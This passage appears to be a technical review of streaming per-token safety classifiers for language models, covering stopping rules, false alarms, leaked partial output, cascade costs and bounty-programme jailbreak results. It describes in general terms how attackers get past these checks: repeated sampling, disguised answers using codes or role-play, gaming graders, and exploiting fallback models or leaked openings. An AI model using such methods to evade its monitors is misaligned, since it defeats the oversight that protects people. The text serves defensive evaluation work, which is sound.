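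But an attacker who samples repeatedly doesn't need to see them, and can keep drawing until a harmful response happens to score low enough. TrajGuard's tests used greedy decoding, so they can't show how often this would happen. Like the red flag token, these methods still need a test on thousands of harmful draws, including some from prompts that usually lead to harmless responses.

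## When should a flag stop the response, and what do the checks cost?

A probe or classifier produces a score at each token, and the provider has to decide how much evidence is enough to stop a response. That choice affects how often harmless users lose their answers and how much harmful text reaches the user before the stop.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a check wrongly flags each harmless token with probability f, independently of the others, and the provider stops the response at the first flag. The chance of stopping a harmless response of T tokens is

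1 − (1 − f)^T

To stop only 0.05% of harmless 1,000-token responses, the check would need an f of about 0.0000005, or one wrong flag per two million tokens. At that rate, it would stop 0.005% of harmless 100-token responses and 0.5% of 10,000-token ones, so people who ask for long reports or programs would lose their answers most often.

Real checks don't need to be quite so accurate, because the scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated. If scores moved in blocks of 50 tokens, a 1,000-token response would give the check 20 chances to go wrong instead of 1,000, and f could be 50 times higher.

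*From Judgment to Interference* measured how false alarms add up. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained to classify complete responses, wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. The same kind of classifier wrongly flagged 36.8% when it ran after every token, more than five times as many. If each check had carried an independent 6.7% risk, the classifier would have stopped almost every response, so correlation between the checks kept the false alarm rate much lower.

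### Rules for stopping

The simplest rule is to stop a response at the first token whose score passes a threshold, as the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built do. This is the fastest rule, but one misleading score can end a harmless response. Anthropic reduced the problem by training its checks to avoid isolated spikes and, in its later probes, by averaging scores over neighbouring tokens. A provider can also leave the scores unchanged and wait for more evidence before stopping the response.

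The Streaming Content Monitor, the classifier introduced in *From Judgment to Interference*, stops a response once it has flagged k tokens, not necessarily consecutive ones. If errors are independent and k is 3, the per-token false alarm rate f can be about 0.00015, 300 times what a single threshold allows, while the check still stops only 0.05% of harmless 1,000-token responses. However, the count never resets, so false alarms grow quickly with length. At 10,000 tokens, the same check would stop 19% of harmless responses, compared with 0.5% under the single threshold.

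Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of flags that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful responses caught from about 99% to 91%. With about 9% of harmful responses missed instead of 1%, an attacker would need only about 11 times as many attempts as with no check, rather than 100 times as many. A rule that seems a sensible compromise for ordinary users can therefore remove most of the protection against a persistent attacker.

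The researchers trained and tested the monitor on 29,000 prompt-response pairs. They labelled individual words, marking the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. The largest version wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses. It stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and stopped about half of them within the first 10%.

The monitor could not have achieved these results by judging the prompt alone. Of the harmless responses in the dataset, 37% were replies to harmful prompts, so a check that flagged every harmful prompt would have had a false alarm rate of about 37%. But a model without safety training wrote around 40% of the harmful responses that the researchers collected and none of the harmless ones. The monitor may have partly learned to recognise that model's style, which would make its accuracy and speed look better than they would be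 on other data.

*HaloGuard 2.0* describes a classifier that stops a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The higher threshold lets it catch a harmful answer of a single token, and requiring two tokens at the lower threshold keeps it from stopping on isolated moderate spikes. The developers rejected any rule that could not flag a harmful answer of one to three tokens. They note that rules requiring long runs of high scores do well on benchmarks because very short harmful answers are rare there. However, their multilingual version requires three consecutive tokens at 0.675 or above, so it cannot flag shorter harmful answers.

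The table compares four rules on three invented responses. The first is a harmless story with isolated scores of 0.8 at tokens 40, 200 and 390. The second is a harmful answer of two tokens, both scoring 0.98. The third turns harmful at token 150 and scores 0.8 from then on.

| Rule | Harmless story | Two-token harmful answer | Harmful from token 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.70 | Stops at 40 | Stops at 1 | Stops at 150 |
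| Three tokens at 0.70, anywhere | Stops at 390 | Never stops | Stops at 152 |
| Three in a row at 0.70 | Never stops | Never stops | Stops at 152 |
| One at 0.975, or two in a row at 0.70 | Never stops | Stops at 1 | Stops at 151 |

Yu and colleagues instead reduce the number of checks. Their classifier, SentGuard, runs at the end of each sentence, so a 160-token response with 16 short sentences gets 16 checks. Across five test sets, it caught 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless ones at some point. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, which checks every token, the corresponding averages were 69.6% and 9.3%.

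The two classifiers also had different training data, so these results don't show that sentences are a better unit than tokens. By itself, training on partial responses raised the share of harmful responses that SentGuard caught within two sentences from 61% to 89% on one test set. Qwen3Guard-Stream also had slightly fewer false alarms on two of the five sets. A fair comparison would train both kinds of check on the same examples. Sentence checks also depend on punctuation to find sentence boundaries, which works less well for code and tables.

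### What the user has already read

If a provider displays text as the model produces it, the user has already received any harmful tokens that came before the stop. Sharma and colleagues tested how much this mattered using 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts. Their system blocked 96.7% of the attempts, some at the prompt and the rest during the response. When the block came during the response, the researchers cut the response at the token where the classifier would have stopped it and asked a language model whether the text before the cut was harmful. The model judged it harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

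That share is small, but it matters when an attacker can sample repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1.17% chance of leaking a harmful opening, 100 attempts would have a 69% chance of producing at least one. The real figure could be quite different, since the test pooled many kinds of jailbreak and some probably leaked far more often than others.

An attacker might also try to combine several openings. Suppose the information takes 600 tokens and each stopped response reveals a random 30-token piece of it. Collecting all 20 pieces would take about 72 stopped responses on average. In practice, responses to the same request tend to begin with the same material, so most openings would repeat it. The attacker would also trigger 72 flags, far more than a provider needs to notice an account. Leaked openings are therefore most dangerous when the important information is short and comes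 early.

The software that carries out the stop can also fail. When outside testers attacked Anthropic's first prototype, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the serving software, which let testers receive up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words, enough for a short answer) after the classifier had flagged a response. The classifier had worked correctly, so testing only its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

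### What can follow a flag

According to Anthropic's documentation, when a streaming classifier intervenes on Claude 4 or a later model, the service ends the response and sends the application a stop reason of "refusal", with a category and an explanation. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, the turn ends and the session goes idle. The application keeps the text that arrived before the stop. A developer can hide this text from users, but an attacker who sends requests directly to the API can read it.

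A stop can also disrupt the rest of a conversation. In 2025, Anthropic told developers to remove or change the refused turn before continuing, because Claude would otherwise keep refusing. The service still reported the usage for billing, but it supplied no message for the user. Unless the developer writes one, someone whose harmless answer is cut off may see only a broken response.

A provider can hide the newest tokens until the check has caught up. If a check usually takes 30 tokens to recognise harm and the provider holds back 40, the user normally sees none of the harmful text. *HaloGuard 2.0* recommends a short buffer like this when a provider can't tolerate any leakage on the most serious subjects. SentGuard always uses a buffer. It checks each sentence while the main model writes the next one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed.

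**Asking a stronger classifier.** A flag can trigger a second check instead of a refusal. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute scores all the traffic, and a more accurate one that uses more compute scores only what the first flags. The first can then raise many false alarms without causing many mistaken refusals. In the production system described by Cunningham and colleagues, a linear probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Only 0.05% of traffic ends in a refusal, so about 110 exchanges go to the second stage for each one refused.

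In an earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their red-team examples, because the second stage never scores the responses that the first one misses. OpenAI has instead used a fast first-stage classifier that detects whether the content concerns biology at all. A topic filter may be harder to get past than a filter that looks for jailbreaks, since an attacker has to disguise the whole subject. However, it also sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second classifier, which uses more compute.

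After a flag, a provider can have the model write a new response or pass the request to a different model. Regeneration gives a harmless user another chance of a complete answer, but it also gives an attacker more attempts per request. Suppose a jailbreak makes the model comply half the time and the check misses 2% of harmful responses. A single attempt then has a 1% chance of getting a harmful response past the check. If the provider regenerates up to three times after a flag, the chance per request rises to about 1.85%. When the model rarely complies, the increase is negligible because few responses are flagged.

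Anthropic now tells developers how to retry a refused request on a fallback model. An early version of its *Handling stop reasons* page advised developers who often saw refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 to try the older Sonnet 4, because it had different usage restrictions. Retrying makes sense if the fallback model lacks the knowledge to give dangerous help. Otherwise, the fallback needs its own check, or a flag would send the attacker to a less protected model.

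**Choosing safer tokens.** *Root Defence Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that changes the response while the model is writing it. At each step, the method estimates the activations that each of the model's most probable next tokens would produce. A small linear classifier, trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, scores these activations, and the method picks the token with the least harmful score. In one example, a response about stealing a car began as if to answer the question, then went on to say that doing so was "not advisable".

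On Vicuna-7B, the average share of harmful requests that received an answer fell from 42.3% to 5.3%. None of the five models tested refused more harmless requests than before. Ratings of answers to harmless requests fell slightly, for example from 4.63 to 4.42 out of 5 on Llama 2. But the software can only choose from tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability, so it may fail if none of them leads to a safe answer.

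Zeng and colleagues also report that their defence speeds up generation, from 42 to 73 tokens per second on Vicuna-7B. The gain comes from a small added network that predicts activations with little compute. Without it, the defence slowed the model to 21 tokens per second, and the researchers didn't give the undefended model a similar shortcut. They drew only five responses per request, so the results give little evidence about persistent sampling. Later methods of steering a response include self-correction after a red flag token and Garg and Yu's TRACE.

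### Computing power and delay

Sharma and colleagues estimated that their improved classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of this probably came from checking prompts, which made up roughly 97% of the tokens in the traffic they sampled. The average prompt had about 19,300 tokens, including earlier conversation and documents, and the average response had about 600. The estimate used Anthropic's public prices per token and assumed that the response classifier ran on whole responses, so it may not match the true cost of checking responses as they stream.

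Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems, setting the computing cost of the older pair of classifiers at 100.

| System | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. A newer classifier and more efficient software account for a factor of three, and the rest of the saving comes from how much traffic each stage handles. In the cascade of two classifiers, the first scored all traffic and the second scored about 10% of it. The first needed about a third as much compute as the second for the same traffic. The total was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to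 run the second classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that total.

A probe removes almost all of that first-stage compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe sends on 5.5% of traffic, the total falls by a factor of eight, from 0.43 to about 0.055. If the older pair still added roughly a quarter to the compute needed to run the model, the new system would add less than 1%.

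Checks can also delay the response, even when the average time per token is low. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports 0.37 milliseconds per token when one H100 graphics processor checks 64 responses at once. That figure is each response's share of the processor's time, but each response has to wait for the whole step, which takes 23.7 milliseconds. The check can therefore keep up with a model that writes about 42 tokens per second, but would slow a faster one if the provider waited for every verdict. Checking a single response takes almost as long, at 22.2 milliseconds per token, though the developers expect better software to reduce this.

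Yu and colleagues estimated delays by replaying stored responses at different speeds. Each SentGuard check took 36 milliseconds, so pausing the main model for every check would add 576 milliseconds to a 16-sentence response. When each check ran while the model wrote the next sentence, only the last check added delay at speeds up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the model finished each sentence before the check on the previous one was done, and the total delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

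These totals leave out the wait for the first words. The user sees nothing until the first sentence is complete and has passed its check. At 40 tokens per second, a ten-token sentence takes 250 milliseconds to write and another 36 to check. This delay is barely noticeable in a chat, but it would matter more in a spoken conversation or if the opening sentence were long.

Stopping early also saves some computation. SentGuard saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per harmful response, depending on the test set. The saving is small on ordinary traffic, where harmful responses are rare. If one response in 1,000 were harmful and each stop saved 451 tokens, the average saving across all responses would be less than half a token.

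### Harmless users per attacker caught

Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, its chat service. Sharma and colleagues had put robustness first and did not intend to release the system. Their improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by just 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. When they applied the same method to the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the rate was about 1.74%.

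The production system refused 0.05% of traffic in a December 2025 trial that ran alongside the real service. This is not directly comparable with the 0.38% figure, because the measurements differ in date, subject and models. The improvement is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one, so the probe's main benefits were lower computing cost and better resistance to attack.

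Even a low false-alarm rate affects many people when attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million users in a week, and 100 of them are attackers who each obtain one harmful response. The check catches 98 of those responses. Each of the other 999,900 users receives 20 harmless responses. The table shows how many of these users lose at least one answer, assuming that every refusal in Anthropic's figures is a false alarm and that false alarms are independent.

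| Harmless responses stopped | Harmless users stopped at least once | Harmless users per attacker caught |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | Almost all 999,900 | About 10,200 |
| 0.38% | About 73,300 | About 750 |
| 0.05% | About 9,950 | About 100 |

With only one attacker among the million users, there would be about 10,000 interrupted answers for each attacker caught. The true numbers should be somewhat lower, because some of the refused requests really were attempts at misuse. A provider may accept 100 interrupted answers for each attacker caught if the harm is a chemical weapon, but probably not if it is a slanted political article. That ratio would also be far too high to justify closing accounts after a single flag.

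False alarms don't fall evenly on users either. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions. If all the false alarms in the 0.05% case fell on the 1% of users who work in chemistry or similar fields, 5% of those users' responses would be stopped. They would lose an average of one answer each per week, and about 6,400 of them would lose at least one in a given week.

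## How well have per-token checks held up under sustained attack?

Most error rates for per-token checks are measured on fixed sets of responses. Paid attackers are a harder test because they can study a check and look for what it misses. Anthropic has published the largest tests of this kind. It gives outsiders a list of forbidden questions about weapons and rewards them for finding a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions. Building a weapon takes many steps, so the company worries more about a reusable strategy than about one lucky response.

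The attackers in these tests mostly invent and revise strategies instead of sampling one prompt thousands of times. The tests therefore measure how hard it is to find a way past the check, which is only part of what matters against repeated sampling.

### The first programme and the public demonstration

In Anthropic's first programme, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a prompt classifier and a streaming response classifier. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report.

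The researchers graded responses against a checklist of key information, which a language model compiled from an unguarded model's answers. A response counted as a success if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

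Some questions were much harder than others, as in the best-of-N experiments. Only four reports answered the hardest question to the half-detail standard, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

The attackers who submitted the best reports mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others elicited very long answers that earned points by covering a lot of material. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the programme doesn't show how well a usable system could resist attack.

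In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public, this time covering only chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people tried to get the model to answer eight questions, spending about 3,700 hours and holding more than 300,000 chats. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case.

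All four successes came in the last two days of the week. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success and effort was even across the week, that would happen only about 0.7% of the time. The participants were probably learning as they went, and the prizes that Anthropic announced on the third day may have increased their efforts. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes a constant p, so it would have described this test poorly. The participants also had advantages over real attackers, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

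### Serious vulnerabilities per query

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems by counting what they call high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as that of a model without safeguards. Some systems received far more attacks than others, so the researchers divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries. They counted only queries from users whom the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, which leaves out anyone using the free access for other purposes.

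| System | Model protected | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production system (probe and classifier) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

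The production system's rate is about a quarter of the oldest system's, but it is based on a single vulnerability. The intervals in the table assume each count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events, and the intervals for these two systems overlap heavily. If the two were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities would be in the production system. At its current rate, the production system would have to be tested with roughly nine times as many queries before its interval fell entirely below the oldest system's.

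The evidence is somewhat stronger when the three newer systems are combined. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, the oldest would have 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs are harder to break, but it can't show which newer design is best.

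These calculations understate the uncertainty because queries are not independent. One person may spend thousands of queries developing a single idea, and the second vulnerability found may be a small variation on the first.

The conditions also changed between tests. The systems protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 to matter much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers the old questions with their grading checklists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, but they also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them.

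Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system let attackers get answers to all eight questions at half detail. These four took an average of 27 hours to find, by the attackers' own estimates. The exchange classifier had one such vulnerability, which took 100 hours to find. Attackers spent an estimated total of 1,736 hours on the production system and found no attack that got answers to all eight questions. They found one serious vulnerability in that system, which took 30 hours, longer than the quickest discovery in any of the other systems.

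A paid programme can also miss weaknesses that more skilled attackers would find. Nobody in the bounty programme got the model guarded by the cascade of two classifiers to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### Which safeguard stopped the attack?

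These tests measure whole systems, in which the model may refuse, a prompt check may block the request, or a per-token check may stop the response. To separate these effects, Sharma and colleagues reran a random 10% of the queries from their first programme with different safeguards in place.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and prompt classifier | 2% |
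| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

With the prompt classifier already in place, adding the streaming response classifier cut the success rate to a quarter, so an attacker making independent attempts would need about four times as many. This gain is useful but much smaller than the factor of 50 that a 2% miss rate would give. The response classifier might have shown a larger effect without the prompt classifier, because the two probably stop many of the same attacks, but the researchers didn't report that result.

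The comparison is also hard to interpret because the success rate was only 16% without safeguards. The researchers suggest it was this low because attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, so even an unguarded model often gave an answer that didn't count as a success.

A prompt guard can get credit for attacks it had no part in stopping. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, an August study, separated a guard's refusals from those of the model behind it. This is easy for a tester, because a guard that blocks a prompt returns a fixed message and the model never answers. They tested the text classifier WildGuard with two open models that accept both text and images, using 100 harmful prompts in each condition. The guard's share of all refusals depended on what it received:

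- When the harmful request was in an image, which a text classifier can't process, the guard blocked nothing and its share was 0%.
- When the guard received a disguised text request exactly as an attacker would send it, it blocked 28–30 prompts and the models refused another 34–44, so its share was 41–45%.
- When the researchers gave the guard the original request without the disguise, it blocked 98 prompts and its share was 99%.

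The last condition can't occur in practice, because a provider that had the plain request wouldn't need to detect the disguised one. Yet some published evaluations test defences this way. The largest measured benefit of another defence fell from 63 percentage points to 3 when that defence received only what the attacker had sent. Zhang, Guan and colleagues traced the problem to released test software that stores the plain request in a single field and passes it to every stage of the defence.

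A guard's share of refusals can overstate the harm it prevents, because the model might have refused some of those requests anyway. Without a guard, Pixtral-12B had a 60% attack success rate on image requests. A guard that could process images cut the rate to 2%, but with two text-only guards it stayed at about 60%.

The study tested prompt guards, but its lesson also applies to checks on responses. A tester should record whether the model refused, the check stopped a harmful response in time, or a harmful response got through, because only the last two outcomes can be used to estimate the miss rate m. The red flag token test, with at most 16 draws per request, also counted refusals as successes for the defence.

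### Tests from late 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. However, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), reported a similar increase for some models, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, as capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the gains to engineering work on safeguards. Neither source separates the effect of per-token checks from that of other safeguards.

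Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers a longer period of attack on its deployed classifiers. Since May 2025, an average of more than 100 people a month had taken part in its bounty programme, which offered up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Anthropic knew of none that had become public in that time, but bounty hunters and outside testers had found some privately. It had fixed all but the most recent of these, though more slowly than it had hoped.

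Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 describes a newer cascade of a probe and a classifier, aimed at cyberattacks. In a public bounty programme, attackers made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that each worked on a single task, in both cases one of the simpler ones.

With no successes in 100,000 independent attempts, the true rate of universal jailbreaks could still be as high as 0.03 per thousand. That is above the 0.019 per thousand that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their oldest system, although they used a different subject and definition of success. The public test also used Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. A private test on Fable 5 had no successes in 2,000 submissions.

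The bounty programme was an especially limited test of repeated sampling. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Anthropic lists both restrictions among its reasons for caution.

Expert testers at AISI made faster progress. Within a few hours, they found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. About two days later, they had extended it to tasks in which the model acts over many steps, and sometimes got several harmful steps in a row. When Fable 5 launched, they were still testing and had not reliably completed any long task. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because its testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to longer tasks.

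Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, used repeated attempts and custom software to get Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The testers had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. The method did not give them a universal jailbreak. A third group, 10a Labs, tried for about 20 hours to get the model to create ransomware but failed.

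Anthropic's automated attacker came closer to a persistent sampling attack. The attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safety training, could direct the target model for up to 400 turns and go back or start again after a block. It completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, but 5% on Fable 5. This is good evidence that the new safeguards made automated attacks much harder. But the system card doesn't give the success rate by number of attempts, so the 5% might rise with more runs.

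The timing of a flag also matters in long tasks. The same system card reports that, on a benchmark in which models try to exploit known software flaws, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. Much of the early work may have been harmless preparation, but a test that counts any flagged run as stopped should also report what the model had achieved before the flag.

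Testers and providers don't always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have used several AI agents to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the published examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic later published a draft scale for the severity of such attacks. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale has five levels and four measures, including how much capability the attacker gains and how broad that gain is. With a shared scale, a tester could report how often attackers reach each level instead of one total that mixes trivial and dangerous successes.

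### Disguised answers

The main weakness of these checks is that they can miss a harmful response when its meaning is disguised. In the 2025 public demonstration, the most successful strategies included codes, role-play and harmless-looking substitutes for sensitive words. Exchange classifiers and probes can recognise some of these disguises, but neither is guaranteed to recognise a new one.

Disguises also reduce the model's accuracy. The science questions that Cunningham and colleagues used have four answer options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The disguise that cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% left it with about 15% of its usual advantage over guessing. The milder one cut its accuracy to 49%, which left about half of that advantage.

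The loss of accuracy matters most when an attacker needs many correct answers. If each answer were independently correct at these rates, the chance of getting ten right would be about 5% without a disguise, 0.08% with the milder disguise and 0.001% with the stronger one. These figures only illustrate how quickly mistakes add up, because real weapons questions are not multiple choice and some errors would be easy to notice.

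Repeated sampling can make up for poor accuracy only if the attacker can recognise a correct answer. The demonstration's automatic grader did this for the participants. A real attacker without expert knowledge might have to follow the instructions to find out whether they work, which is slow and risky. Best-of-N is therefore more dangerous when success is easy to check, as with attack software, than when checking requires a laboratory.

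Anthropic's risk report also found, in limited testing, that most of the privately discovered jailbreaks seemed to make the model less capable. Both disguises in the science test could be understood without the prompt, so that test doesn't show how much accuracy the model loses when the prompt defines a private code.

### What a test of repeated sampling needs

None of these tests ran a per-token check on thousands of responses to the same request and reported how the attack success rate changed with the number of responses. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 responses per request in *Depth, Not Breadth* but didn't test a streaming check. Anthropic's programmes involved far more queries, but the published results don't show how many were repeated attempts with the same prompt.

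A suitable test would report the share of requests lost, meaning those with at least one success, after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 draws or more. An average over single draws can mislead. SAGE allowed far fewer harmful draws than Llama Guard 3 but lost about as many requests. The share lost can also vary a lot between runs when success is rare, so a tester should repeat the whole experiment. In one of the SAGE experiments by Zhang and colleagues, changing the random seed lowered the share from 15 requests in 100 to 8, while the success rate per draw barely changed.

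The draws also have to be different attempts. A simple check is to count distinct responses, but a defence that replaces blocked answers with a standard refusal will produce many identical responses even when it works well. With a per-token check, the tester can avoid this by letting the model finish every response in private and recording where the check would have stopped it. The tester can then also see whether the response was harmful and how much of it the user would have received.

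A judge's errors add up over repeated draws, just as successful attacks do. If a judge wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless responses as harmful, a request that never produces a harmful response still has a 63% chance of counting as broken after 1,000 draws. Zhang and colleagues found that two automatic judges agreed on only 87.6% of 310,000 responses. Switching judges changed the number of requests lost under SAGE by up to 10 in 100. The researchers had checked their main judge against human labels on 100 responses, but none came from a best-of-N attack.

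A test with 100 requests and 10,000 draws each produces a million responses, too many for people to read. A judge with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them as harmful. Reviewers could read every response that the judge flagged and the per-token check let through. They would also need to read a random sample of the rest, because the judge may miss harmful responses, especially disguised ones. In Anthropic's demonstration, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. The company estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result on a second run of the grader.

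Finally, the attackers need time to adapt to the check. Testers who use only prompts collected before the check existed can't learn whether someone could find responses that it consistently misses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access to classifier scores, which helped them refine their attacks. A tester could use these scores to find prompts that often produce harmful responses with low scores. The tester could then sample each prompt thousands of times without seeing the scores, as a real attacker would have to.
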